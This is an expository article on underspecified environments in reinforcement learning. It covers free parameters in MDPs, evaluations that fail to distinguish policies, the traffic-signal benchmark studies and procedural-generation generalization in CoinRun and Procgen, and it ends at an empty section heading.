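# Underspecified Environments in Reinforcement Learning

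## What an environment leaves unspecified and how a test can miss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. Researchers call the program an agent and everything it acts on its environment. At each step, the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards from that episode. Training changes the policy to increase the return.

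Building an environment, usually as a simulation, takes many small decisions, such as where to put the walls of a maze, how much friction a simulated floor has, and which tests determine whether an answer to a programming exercise is correct. Designers often pick one convenient value for each detail and keep it. An environment whose details are still open is underspecified, because it could become any of many specific tasks. If training and evaluation both use the designer's choices but the details are different in the real world, two policies with identical scores may behave quite differently in use.

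### Decision processes and free parameters

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Most agents see less than the full state (a robot has a camera image, say, and no map), so the partially observable version, the POMDP, adds a set of observations $O$ and a function $\mathcal{I}$ from states to observations. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return of a policy $\pi$ is

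$$U(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the goal, an agent that arrives at step 10 earns a discounted return of about 0.90, and one that arrives at step 50 earns about 0.61.

A return is hard to interpret on its own. A return of 0.61 is poor in an empty room but may be the best possible in a long maze. Regret accounts for this by measuring the best return achievable in an environment minus the policy's return there. Zero regret means that the policy did as well as possible, so every policy has zero regret in an environment that no policy can solve.

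The underspecified environment got its formal definition from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They take the POMDP, $\langle A,O,S,\mathcal{T},\mathcal{I},\mathcal{R},\gamma\rangle$, and add one element, a set $\Theta$ of free parameters:

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle A,O,\Theta,S,\mathcal{T},\mathcal{I},\mathcal{R},\gamma\rangle .$$

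The transition function now takes a parameter setting as a third input, $\mathcal{T}:S\times A\times\Theta\to\Delta(S)$, where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. Choosing a value $\theta$ determines the effects of actions, which are otherwise undefined, and gives one ordinary POMDP, $\mathcal{M}_\theta$, or a level in the vocabulary of games. Strictly, Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every time step, so a setting is a sequence of values. Their example is a simulated robot pushed by extra forces that vary over time. For a maze with fixed walls, one $\theta$ is enough. The definition was meant for training, in which an adversary chooses the levels, but it works equally well for evaluation.

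Cart-pole, a standard beginner's benchmark, illustrates the definition. A cart slides left or right along a track, and the agent must push it so that a pole hinged on top stays upright. This description leaves out the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and the strength of gravity. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies how such omissions affect comparisons between training methods, and its appendix lists these four quantities for cart-pole. The appendix has similar entries for other benchmarks, such as the heights of the hills in Mountain Car and the lengths of the paddles in Pong. For cart-pole, $\Theta$ is a set of quadruples (cart mass, pole mass, pole length, gravity). The version in the usual software package is a single point in that set, and an agent that balances the pole there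 has solved one level.

Free parameters can include more than physical constants. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes to an environment by the component they affect and gives a gridworld example of each. The agent may start on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom (initial state). Obstacles may move one cell per step instead of standing still (dynamics). The agent's local view may be shifted by one cell (observation). The penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target may both fall from 10 to 1 (reward). Whether the task stays the same after a reward change is debatable, and formalisms differ on it. Jayawardana and colleagues point out that contextual MDPs allow both transitions and rewards to vary across the family, while hidden-parameter MDPs hold the reward fixed. They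 let people who know the domain decide which levels count as instances of one task, a question that mathematics doesn't settle.

### When a test ties two candidates

A test is a set of levels on which evaluators measure returns. Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Two policies tie on a test when $U_\theta(\pi_1)=U_\theta(\pi_2)$ for every $\theta$ in it. A level in which their returns differ is a distinguishing level, so a tie means the test contains no distinguishing levels. Evaluators mostly look at averages with error bars, so in practice a near tie has the same effect as an exact one.

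Two policies that earn the same reward may choose different actions, or the same actions for different reasons. One may have learned the intended goal while the other pursues a proxy goal that earns as much reward in every situation tested.

Training methods can also tie on a test. Jayawardana and colleagues found that four well-known methods all reach the maximum score of 1.0 on the default cart-pole: proximal policy optimization (PPO), trust region policy optimization (TRPO), deep Q-networks (DQN) and augmented random search (ARS). Those scores give no reason to prefer PPO to ARS. The team then built 576 levels from every combination of four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three gravities and three strengths of push. They retrained each method from scratch on each level, so the results compare training methods rather than individual policies. PPO solved 61% of the levels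 optimally and TRPO 56%, while DQN and ARS were well behind in the overall ranking.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It gives all 576 levels equal weight, although gravity ranges from 0.1 to 19.6 and few people need a controller for most of those conditions. All four methods also struggled on nearly 17% of the levels. If some of those levels are physically impossible to balance, low scores on them are not evidence against any method, which is a reason to prefer regret to raw return where regret can be computed. Neither weakness undoes the main finding, since the four methods were tested on the same levels and still performed differently.

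A reward function has no return of its own, so two reward functions are compared by how they rank policies. They tie when they rank policies in the same order in every tested level, so that training on one is as good as training on the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of inferring rewards from observed behaviour, shows that such agreement guarantees little. For any reward function, there is another that is equivalent to it under one transition function but ranks policies very differently under a second. For a wide range of models of behaviour, this problem persists even when the two transition functions differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

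Suppose an action leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either state. Another gives 1,000 in $x$ and −998 in $y$, which also averages 1. As long as the probabilities are equal, every policy has the same expected return under both functions. If the probability of $x$ rises to 51%, the action is still worth 1 under the first function but about 21 under the second. An agent that preferred another action worth 5 would now switch to this one under the second function, but not under the first.

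### Two policies and a hundred levels

Suppose we want to know how likely a test is to miss the difference between two policies, each of which gets a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Policy A succeeds in every level. Policy B always fails in the distinguishing levels and succeeds in all others. The distinguishing levels make up 1% of the distribution from which the evaluator draws and 90% of the levels in deployment.

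| | Share of distinguishing levels | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Deployment | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the evaluator draws 100 levels at random, the chance of drawing no distinguishing level is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, and in that case A and B both score 1.00. In another 37% of tests, exactly one distinguishing level appears and B scores 0.99, which most people would treat as a tie. B therefore scores 0.99 or better in almost three out of four tests, although it scores 0.10 in deployment.

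Testing on more levels makes the evaluator more likely to detect a difference between the policies, but running more episodes on the same levels does not. If the evaluator runs each policy a thousand times on the same 100 levels, the test grows to 100,000 episodes per policy, and the chance of an exact tie is still 37%. The extra episodes only make the estimate of each policy's return on those levels more precise, and when none of the levels distinguishes the policies, those returns are equal. With 299 different levels and one episode on each, the chance of missing every distinguishing level drops below 5%.

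Drawing levels from a different distribution helps even more. If the evaluator suspects which feature matters and samples so that distinguishing levels make up 10% of the draw, 29 levels give the same assurance. It is also common for the simulator never to generate the feature. The share is then zero, and no number of levels is enough. A test with 100,000 episodes can therefore be weaker than one with 29, so an episode count alone is a poor guide to how much a test has covered.

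Unlike the average, a policy's largest regret does not depend on how rare the distinguishing levels are. A succeeds in those levels, which shows that a return of 1 was possible, so B's regret there is 1. Across the whole family, B's largest regret is therefore 1 and A's is 0. Someone choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret would pick A without knowing either percentage, provided that the search over levels finds at least one distinguishing level.

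Training under one set of conditions can leave behaviour under other conditions unspecified. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) demonstrates this in a deliberately artificial setting with a small language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. The experimenters first fine-tuned the model into a mixture of two policies for multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. The "Alice" policy answers correctly under label A and is always one letter off under label B, and the "Bob" policy does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 38.3% to 79.1%, while accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 38.5% to zero. Since the questions are identical, lost knowledge cannot explain the fall. On A-labelled questions, Alice earns the same reward as a policy that answers correctly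 under both labels, so the reward could not favour that policy over Alice. Because the experimenters planted both policies, the result does not show how often ordinary training produces such a pair.

### Evaluation overfitting, and models that part under stress

Researchers worried about this kind of failure before deep reinforcement learning. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, an early workshop paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, complained that many results in the field rested on a very small set of environments and on parameters tuned ad hoc. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made the argument more fully in 2011 in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They define evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well on the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation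 is supposed to represent. Their extreme case is a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car that contains the optimal policy from the start and would therefore beat every competitor that has to learn.

In supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples and can overfit them. This is data overfitting, and testing on fresh data exposes it. Whiteson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because a simulator supplies unlimited fresh data. Data overfitting is then easy to avoid, but the designer can also experiment on the one benchmark environment until nothing about it is uncertain. They call the result environment overfitting, which means customizing a method to the test even if it does worse on the target distribution. They don't object to customizing a method to its target distribution even if it does worse everywhere else, which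 they call fitting.

Their remedy is a generalized environment $G=\langle\Theta,\mu\rangle$, where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over them. (Nine years later, Dennis and colleagues use $\Theta$ for the parameters that generate the environments.) In the open version, everyone knows $G$, and the evaluator draws fresh environments from it for the final test. In the secret version, a trusted third party keeps $G$ hidden, and the designer sees only a fixed batch of tuning environments. Designers in the open version can adapt to a $G$ that matches the real target poorly, and secrecy guards against this. Keeping $G$ secret is feasible for a competition but probably not for comparisons spread over years.

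As a proof of concept, Whiteson and colleagues compared three ways of dividing up the range of values that an agent observes. One adapted its range during learning, one used a single fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater" knew the correct range in advance. They tested these on randomized versions of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World, trying 3,024 configurations of each approach on 25 environments and then running the best ones on 100 new environments. The adaptive approach beat the fixed one on all three benchmarks, significantly at the 5% level, and roughly matched the cheater. With only a single environment, the designer would have looked up the correct range, and adapting would have had no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues concede that they built the distribution to favour the adaptive method. The experiment shows that a single-environment test can miss a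 real difference, but not how often this happens.

Underspecification became a common term in machine learning with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and a large group of co-authors. The paper studies supervised learning, so it involves no policies or levels. In the journal version (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. They run one pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. They then stress-test the resulting models on data that differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice.

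D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers of a common design, ResNet-50, on the same images. The models' accuracy on the standard ImageNet validation set was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, so for ordinary purposes they were interchangeable. But on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of pictures with damage such as pixelation, motion blur and altered contrast, accuracy on some corruptions varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images (D'Amour and Heller, 2021, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*). Models that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another. Larger models first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when only the seed of the final training stage changed, so a bigger dataset did not prevent models with similar standard accuracy from differing on damaged images.

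The other experiment used a research system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Validation on randomly held-out photographs showed no problem. D'Amour and Heller then broke the results down by camera type, including one type that never appeared in training. On that camera, the results of models that differed only in their seed varied more than one would expect from the standard validation. Camera type acts as a free parameter here because the training data fixed it by accident and it changes when a clinic buys new equipment.

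As a remedy, D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down stress tests for every system meant for real use. This is sensible, but someone must first think to test a factor such as the camera. D'Amour and Heller acknowledge this limit, noting that the work needs domain expertise and has to be repeated as requirements and the world change.

### Problems that resemble a tie

A wrongly written reward is a different fault. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for every gram of dust it collects, the robot may empty its bin onto the carpet and start over. The reward then conflicts with the designer's intention in the level being tested, and anyone watching the robot can see the problem. In the example of A and B, the reward is correct in every level, including the distinguishing levels, where B rightly earns nothing. The flaw is in the choice of levels for the test.

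Ordinary overfitting is a gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data from the same source, so a held-out test set reveals it. A held-out test does not distinguish policies that score equally well in training, because the held-out levels come from the same distribution as the training levels and also lack the features that would separate those policies. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural mismatch, in which the best predictor in the training domain is wrong for deployment. Choosing a different top scorer does not fix a mismatch, but when the problem is underspecification, the same procedure may well have produced a candidate that works, even though the test results cannot be used to identify it.

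A tie is easiest to confuse with noise between random seeds, especially because D'Amour and Heller use seeds to produce their candidate models. Seed noise makes the same method score a little better or worse from run to run, and averaging over more runs gives a steadier estimate of the method's performance. But a clinic installs one trained model, not the average of fifty. If that model performs badly on photographs from the new camera, it will do so again on the same photographs, and training fifty more models would only measure more precisely how much the models differ.

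## Traffic signal control across 164 intersections

Jayawardana and colleagues ran cart-pole as a side experiment, but their main case is traffic signal control, where the variety of levels comes from real streets rather than simulator settings. A large city has hundreds or thousands of intersections with signals. Claiming that a training method solves the task implies that it works at most of them, but the evidence usually comes from a few.

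### Why one task is many levels

A signal controller decides which streams of traffic get a green light. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon (2021) describe this task as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the current lights and sensor data about approaching traffic, such as queue lengths, speeds and waiting times. A phase is one movement through the intersection, such as the left turn from the north, and an action gives green to a set of phases whose paths don't cross. In their setup, each action lasts ten seconds, and the first three are yellow if the signal changes. The reward is usually a penalty that grows with queues, waiting time or delay.

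This description doesn't specify the intersection. The number of lanes, the permitted turns, the speed limit and the amount of traffic are free parameters, and each combination of values is a different level. The levels that count as instances of one task form an environment family. The best policy varies across the family. For example, a long left-turn phase clears the queue where many drivers turn left but wastes green time where hardly any do.

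Jayawardana and colleagues use the term "point MDP-based evaluation" (single-level evaluation, for short) for judging a method by one or a few levels. They describe three ways researchers choose the level. Some take a more or less arbitrary member of the family, such as one real intersection. Others use a generic level that is supposed to be typical, as in a chemotherapy study that trained its agent on a generic model of cancer progression. A third group uses a simplified level, as in a chemistry paper that modelled its instruments as free of error.

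Two methods can easily tie on a simplified level. In one of the team's experiments, a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter flies through an obstacle course, and its score is the fraction of the course it covers before it crashes or reaches the end. The team trained PPO and TRPO separately on each of five versions of the course. On the simplified version, where the upper obstacles have zero length, the two methods did equally well. On a version with short upper obstacles, PPO scored about 0.75 higher, out of a maximum of 1. The team had checked that all five versions were solvable, so the doubt about impossible cart-pole levels doesn't apply here.

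Jayawardana and colleagues suspect that designers also fit other choices to the standard level without noticing. For example, the usual reward for swinging up a pendulum penalizes large torques. A penalty that suits the standard pendulum may be too strong for a heavier one, which needs more torque, and training then fails for a reason that has little to do with the training method.

### Six controllers in Salt Lake City

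The six controllers in the traffic study come from RESCO, the benchmark that Ault and Sharon published in 2021. Earlier researchers had built their own traffic scenarios, often tailored to the algorithm they were proposing, so nobody could tell which algorithm was best. Ault and Sharon instead put the algorithms into one established traffic simulator, SUMO, with street layouts and calibrated traffic from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. They took a single intersection, a corridor and a congested downtown area from each city, which gave the field a shared test with only six tasks.

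Two of the controllers do not learn. The fixed-time controller runs through a set cycle and gives each phase a set duration, which Jayawardana and colleagues fine-tuned. Max pressure gives green to the phases with the highest "pressure", roughly the queue on the incoming lanes minus the queue on the lanes that the cars would move into. The other four use deep reinforcement learning:

- IDQN trains a separate deep Q-network for each intersection. The network estimates the long-run value of each possible action.
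- IPPO uses nearly the same network but trains it with PPO.
- MPLight is a deep Q-learning method that uses pressure as both its observation and its reward.
- MPLight* adds the richer sensor data that IDQN receives.

The environment family is based on Salt Lake City, Utah, and combines OpenStreetMap data with the state transport department's traffic records. Six features describe an intersection: the number of lanes, their length, the speed limit, the vehicle inflow, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. Lanes are 261 metres long on average, with a standard deviation of 193 metres. The standard deviation of the inflow is more than ten times its mean, so a few roads must carry far more traffic than the rest. The main text gives 164 unique intersections and the appendix gives 345. Perhaps 345 real intersections reduce to 164 distinct combinations of features, but Jayawardana and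 colleagues do not explain the difference.

A controller's score at an intersection is its average delay per vehicle, normalized against a simple, untuned fixed-time controller. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 is worse than the baseline. Like regret, the normalized score accounts for a level's difficulty, but more crudely, because it compares each controller with an adequate one rather than the best possible one.

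The overall performance of a method $R$ on a task $T$ is a weighted average over the set of levels $U$:

$$E_R^T=\sum_{i=1}^{|U|}s_{R,i}\,p_{T,i}$$

Here $s_{R,i}$ is the method's score on level $i$, and $p_{T,i}$ is the importance of that level, which in the traffic study is how often such an intersection occurs. An invented city with three kinds of intersection shows how the ranking can flip:

| Kind of intersection | Share of the city | Learned controller | Fixed-time controller |
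|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with turn lanes | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Short approach lanes | 30% | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | | 1.19 | 0.92 |

Across the whole city, the learned controller clearly loses and does worse than the untuned baseline. Researchers who tested only at a wide intersection would report that it wins, 0.80 to 0.95.

When Jayawardana and colleagues reran the controllers on RESCO's single intersection in Ingolstadt, IPPO scored 0.84 and ranked as a good method. Across the Salt Lake City family, it scored about 1.7 and came last of the six. If the score is read as a ratio, IPPO caused about 70% more delay than the untuned baseline. Max pressure and the fine-tuned fixed-time controller, which had a reputation as a weak competitor, both beat all four learned controllers. The learned controllers' scores also varied more from one intersection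 to the next.

As with cart-pole, the team trained each method from scratch on every level, so the learned controllers had already trained on the streets of Salt Lake City. IPPO's 1.7 means that the method often fails to produce a good policy even for an intersection where it has trained. The discussion of game agents below covers how well one policy transfers to new levels.

I'd be more careful about the cause of the reversal.

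The single level was in Germany and the family is in Utah, so the comparison changes the region as well as the number of levels. Tuning may also matter. Jayawardana and colleagues tuned the fixed-time controller, which can be done on an ordinary computer, whereas Ault and Sharon had largely taken the settings for IDQN and IPPO from a software library's defaults, some of them meant for Atari games. If Jayawardana's team kept those settings, part of the gap reflects unequal tuning. The team presents the result only as evidence about single-level evaluation and warns against reading it as evidence against learned traffic control.

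### Other families and the choice of weights

To test whether the problem extends beyond traffic, the team used CARL to build families of environments from three standard control tasks. CARL, a library described in *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022), makes physical properties such as gravity, friction and mass adjustable in well-known environments. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. The comparison adds two training methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3.

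| Family | Levels | Result on the standard level | Result across the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 576 | PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS all tie | PPO first, then TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO looks best | SAC is best |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

Only cart-pole has an exact tie on the standard level. The ranking on the pendulum's standard level has the wrong winner, and the ranking on half-cheetah's has the top two right but the others swapped.

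These rankings weight every level equally, and other weights can change them. When Jayawardana and colleagues drew five sets of weights at random for cart-pole, PPO came first under one set and last under another. In the invented city, if wide intersections made up 80% of the total, ordinary ones 15% and those with short lanes 5%, the learned controller would win, 0.89 to 0.94, with every individual score unchanged. Engineers in New York and Salt Lake City could therefore use the same measurements and reasonably choose different controllers. The formula requires weights that someone has already supplied. Counting intersections is one way to set them, but a city may care more about a downtown junction than a suburban one of an equally common type.

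Testing on several tasks doesn't remove the problem if each task contributes only one level. The team formed every combination of one pendulum level, one half-cheetah level and one level of a continuous version of Mountain Car, and ranked four methods on each combination. SAC came first in 43% of them, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%. SAC also came first on the default levels, but a different method came first in more than half of the combinations.

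Training a new agent for every level is expensive, and a single agent for the whole family would be cheaper. Benjamins and colleagues measured what this costs in performance. Their optimality gap is the average regret over the family,

$$\mathcal{OG}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\mathcal C}}\left[G_{c,\pi^*}-G_{c,\pi}\right],$$

where $c$ is a level, $p_{\mathcal C}$ the distribution over levels, $G_{c,\pi}$ the policy's return and $G_{c,\pi^*}$ the best return possible. Since they did not know the best return, they approximated it by training a specialist on each level. They used 64 cart-poles with different pole lengths. One general agent, trained on all 64 without being told the length, earned at least 30 points less than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes.

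There is a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 10 in one level and 1 in another, and the two levels look the same to the agent. No policy that depends only on what the agent observes can be optimal in both. Benjamins and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for a whole family of levels is guaranteed to exist only if the agent also knows which level it is in. The learned controllers in Salt Lake City avoided this difficulty because they were trained separately at each intersection, but they still did worse in the comparison.

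### Estimating the score from fewer levels

Scoring one learned method on the full traffic family means training 164 policies. A researcher who can train only some of them would ideally choose the levels that contribute most to the total, which are those with the largest $s_{R,i}\,p_{T,i}$. But the scores are unknown until the training is done. Jayawardana and colleagues try three ways of choosing levels without the scores.

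Random sampling with replacement draws levels according to their importance, then averages their scores. A common type may be drawn several times. (The appendix gives a plain sum, but only an average is on the right scale.) The estimate is reasonable on average but varies a lot from one sample to the next.

Sampling without replacement uses each level at most once and weights its score by its importance, rescaled so that the weights in the sample add up to 1. In the traffic study, this gave poor estimates, which were too favourable when intersections with long waits were rare and too unfavourable when they were common. Double counting is a likely explanation, because a more important level is both more likely to be sampled and given more weight once sampled. The method did much better on the three control families, where all levels have equal weight.

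The third option is k-means clustering, which sorts levels into $k$ groups with similar features. The evaluator picks the real level nearest the centre of each group, trains on it, and gives its score the combined weight of the group. Jayawardana and colleagues generally recommend k-means because it was the most consistent option, provided that the budget covers about half of the family, or 82 of the 164 intersections. For families with many features, where k-means works less well, they suggest sampling with replacement.

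Clustering relies on similar levels having similar scores, but they don't always. Benjamins and colleagues tested an agent trained on the standard pendulum at different maximum speeds. The agent did poorly below 0.7 times the default speed and abruptly better above that. If a cluster includes levels on both sides of such a threshold, no single level can represent the whole cluster.

Training on half of the family still means training 328 policies for the four learned controllers, even with only one run per policy. The half figure is also an empirical finding from families of 120 to 576 levels and may not hold for larger ones. If levels are drawn with replacement, the standard error of the estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across levels and $N$ is the number of draws, so it does not depend directly on the size of the family. If $\sigma$ were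 0.5, 20 draws would give a standard error of about 0.11 and 80 draws about 0.06, whether the city had 164 intersections or 16,000. Twenty draws would then be more than enough to distinguish a score of 0.84 from one of 1.7, but distinguishing two methods that differ by 0.02 would take thousands.

An average can also conceal where a method works. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend reporting a performance profile, an idea they take from earlier work on optimization software and reinforcement learning. In one common form, the profile gives the weighted share of levels on which a method scores $\tau$ or better, for every value of $\tau$:

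$$F_R(\tau)=\sum_i p_{T,i}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{R,i}\le\tau].$$

In the invented city, the learned controller beats the baseline ($\tau=1$) at 20% of intersections, and the fixed-time controller beats it at all of them. At the stricter threshold of 0.85, the learned controller still succeeds at 20% of intersections, but the fixed-time controller succeeds at none. The two curves cross, so neither method is better at every threshold. Judging by the underlying scores, a sensible policy would be to install the learned controller at the wide intersections and leave the others on fixed timings.

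The remaining recommendation is to publish environment families as datasets, including weights and the specific levels an evaluator selected. Otherwise, two teams with the same budget may disagree only because they sampled different levels.

### Traffic benchmarks since 2022

The largest published family is *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), by the same first author. It models 16,334 signalized intersections in ten US cities and varies conditions such as weather and traffic to produce nearly a million scenarios. The task is eco-driving rather than signal control. Agents adjust the speed of some cars to reduce the emissions of all of them, while the signals follow fixed timings. Four popular algorithms, each training a policy for a whole city, frequently did no better than a model of human driving, even in the city where they had trained. *IntersectionZoo* shows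 that a family of this size can be built and shared, but it provides no new evidence on how signal controllers rank.

Work on signal control itself has changed less. *Unicorn* (2025) tests its method on eight traffic datasets, graded easy, medium or hard by number of intersections and vehicle arrival rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses one intersection and varies the demand. Its learned controller cuts delay by 11% to 31% compared with an optimized conventional controller, but a version trained on one traffic pattern does worse when the pattern changes substantially. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also uses one intersection, and checks that a policy trained on weekday traffic works on weekends. Both 2026 studies vary demand but keep the street layout fixed,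 so neither can show whether the advantage would hold at a different intersection.

Better baselines should help, since well-tuned conventional controllers unexpectedly outperformed reinforcement learning in Salt Lake City. Riehl et al. (2026) provide a library of such controllers for SUMO, including max pressure, for consistent comparisons across road networks. The second release of RESCO adds scenarios from Salt Lake City.

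The most systematic recent test is *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which trains controllers in one simulated version of a road network and tests them in an altered version that stands in for the real world. The alterations include faulty detectors, a delay before the lights respond, snow, and a different objective. The benchmark covers ten networks from five locations, 33 alterations and 18 methods for coping with them. A method's success often depended on where it was tested. Methods for handling delayed lights and forbidden phase changes helped reliably, but for the other kinds of alteration, a method that helped on one network could worsen performance on another. The choice of controller mattered less. After the best available correction, two different controllers had losses within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

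Ten networks are few, and Al Rafi and colleagues do not weight them by how common each kind is. Their results are still relevant to the original reversal. The single Ingolstadt intersection, which they adapted from RESCO, is the least congested of the ten. Controllers' performance fell least there when conditions changed, and even the best correction did not improve it. If this is the same intersection on which IPPO scored 0.84, that score came from an unusually easy level.

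## Game agents trained on a limited number of levels

Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new policy for every intersection, so their scores don't measure how a policy performs in an environment it wasn't trained on. Video games are convenient for studying this. With procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random number called a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and reserve some for testing.

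### How many levels it takes

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for such tests. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, its only source of reward, without touching an obstacle. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth trained on an unlimited supply, so nearly every episode was a new level. All nine trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The agent with 100 levels averaged 2.56 million steps on each, although a good player finishes a level in 50 to 500 steps. The ninth agent saw about two million levels and averaged 128 steps on each.

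Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially better on those levels than on new ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the ninth agent did best on new levels. In further runs with 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and all helped. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, which fits the theory discussed below.

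CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the far end of the level. A later section describes a modified version of the game in which the agent ignores the coin.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. The team trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on the full range. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Impossible levels probably don't explain the gap, since the team believes that over 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. The number of levels needed does depend on the agent, because larger networks generalized better from the same 500 levels.

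In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the score on the training levels. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

Another Procgen experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, starting from the first and advancing only when they completed the current one, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

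### Why the best policy in training can fail at test time

A policy that recognizes each training level and replays the right moves gets as much reward in training as one that has learned to play the game. Testing on new levels reveals the difference, and this much is ordinary overfitting. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), identifies a further problem. Training on a limited set of levels leaves an agent uncertain about new ones, and the policy that is best on every training level may handle that uncertainty badly.

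Their demonstration turns image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. The picture contains all the information needed to determine the right label, but after training on 10,000 pictures, the agent still can't classify every new picture correctly.

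Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on this game. It learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, so when it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. They compared it with an agent that guesses at random after a first mistake and another that tries the labels in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the Q-network did worse than the other two on new pictures.

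Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. A policy that always answers "shirt" scores 0 if right and −20 if wrong, for an average of −4. Elimination makes at most one mistake and averages −0.2.

An agent with no memory can't eliminate anything, since it doesn't know what it has already tried. It can still hedge by choosing at random each time. If the true label is $y$ and the agent picks it with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $1/\pi(y)-1$ wrong guesses on average (ignoring the limit of 20). With $p(y)$ as the probability that $y$ is correct, the expected return is

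$$J(\pi)=-\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)}-1\right).$$

When we maximize this with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, $p(y)/\pi(y)^2$ is the same for every label, so $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should say "shirt" two-thirds of the time.

| Policy | Training picture, label known | New picture, 80% shirt and 20% coat |
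|---|---|---|
| Always gives its best guess | 0 | −4.0 |
| Guesses at random, in the best proportions | 0 | −0.8 |
| Eliminates wrong guesses | 0 | −0.2 |

The policies perform equally well on training pictures because there is no uncertainty about those pictures. They perform differently on new pictures because each episode allows several guesses. If it allowed only one, as in ordinary classification, always giving the best guess would be the right policy for new pictures too.

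### The epistemic POMDP

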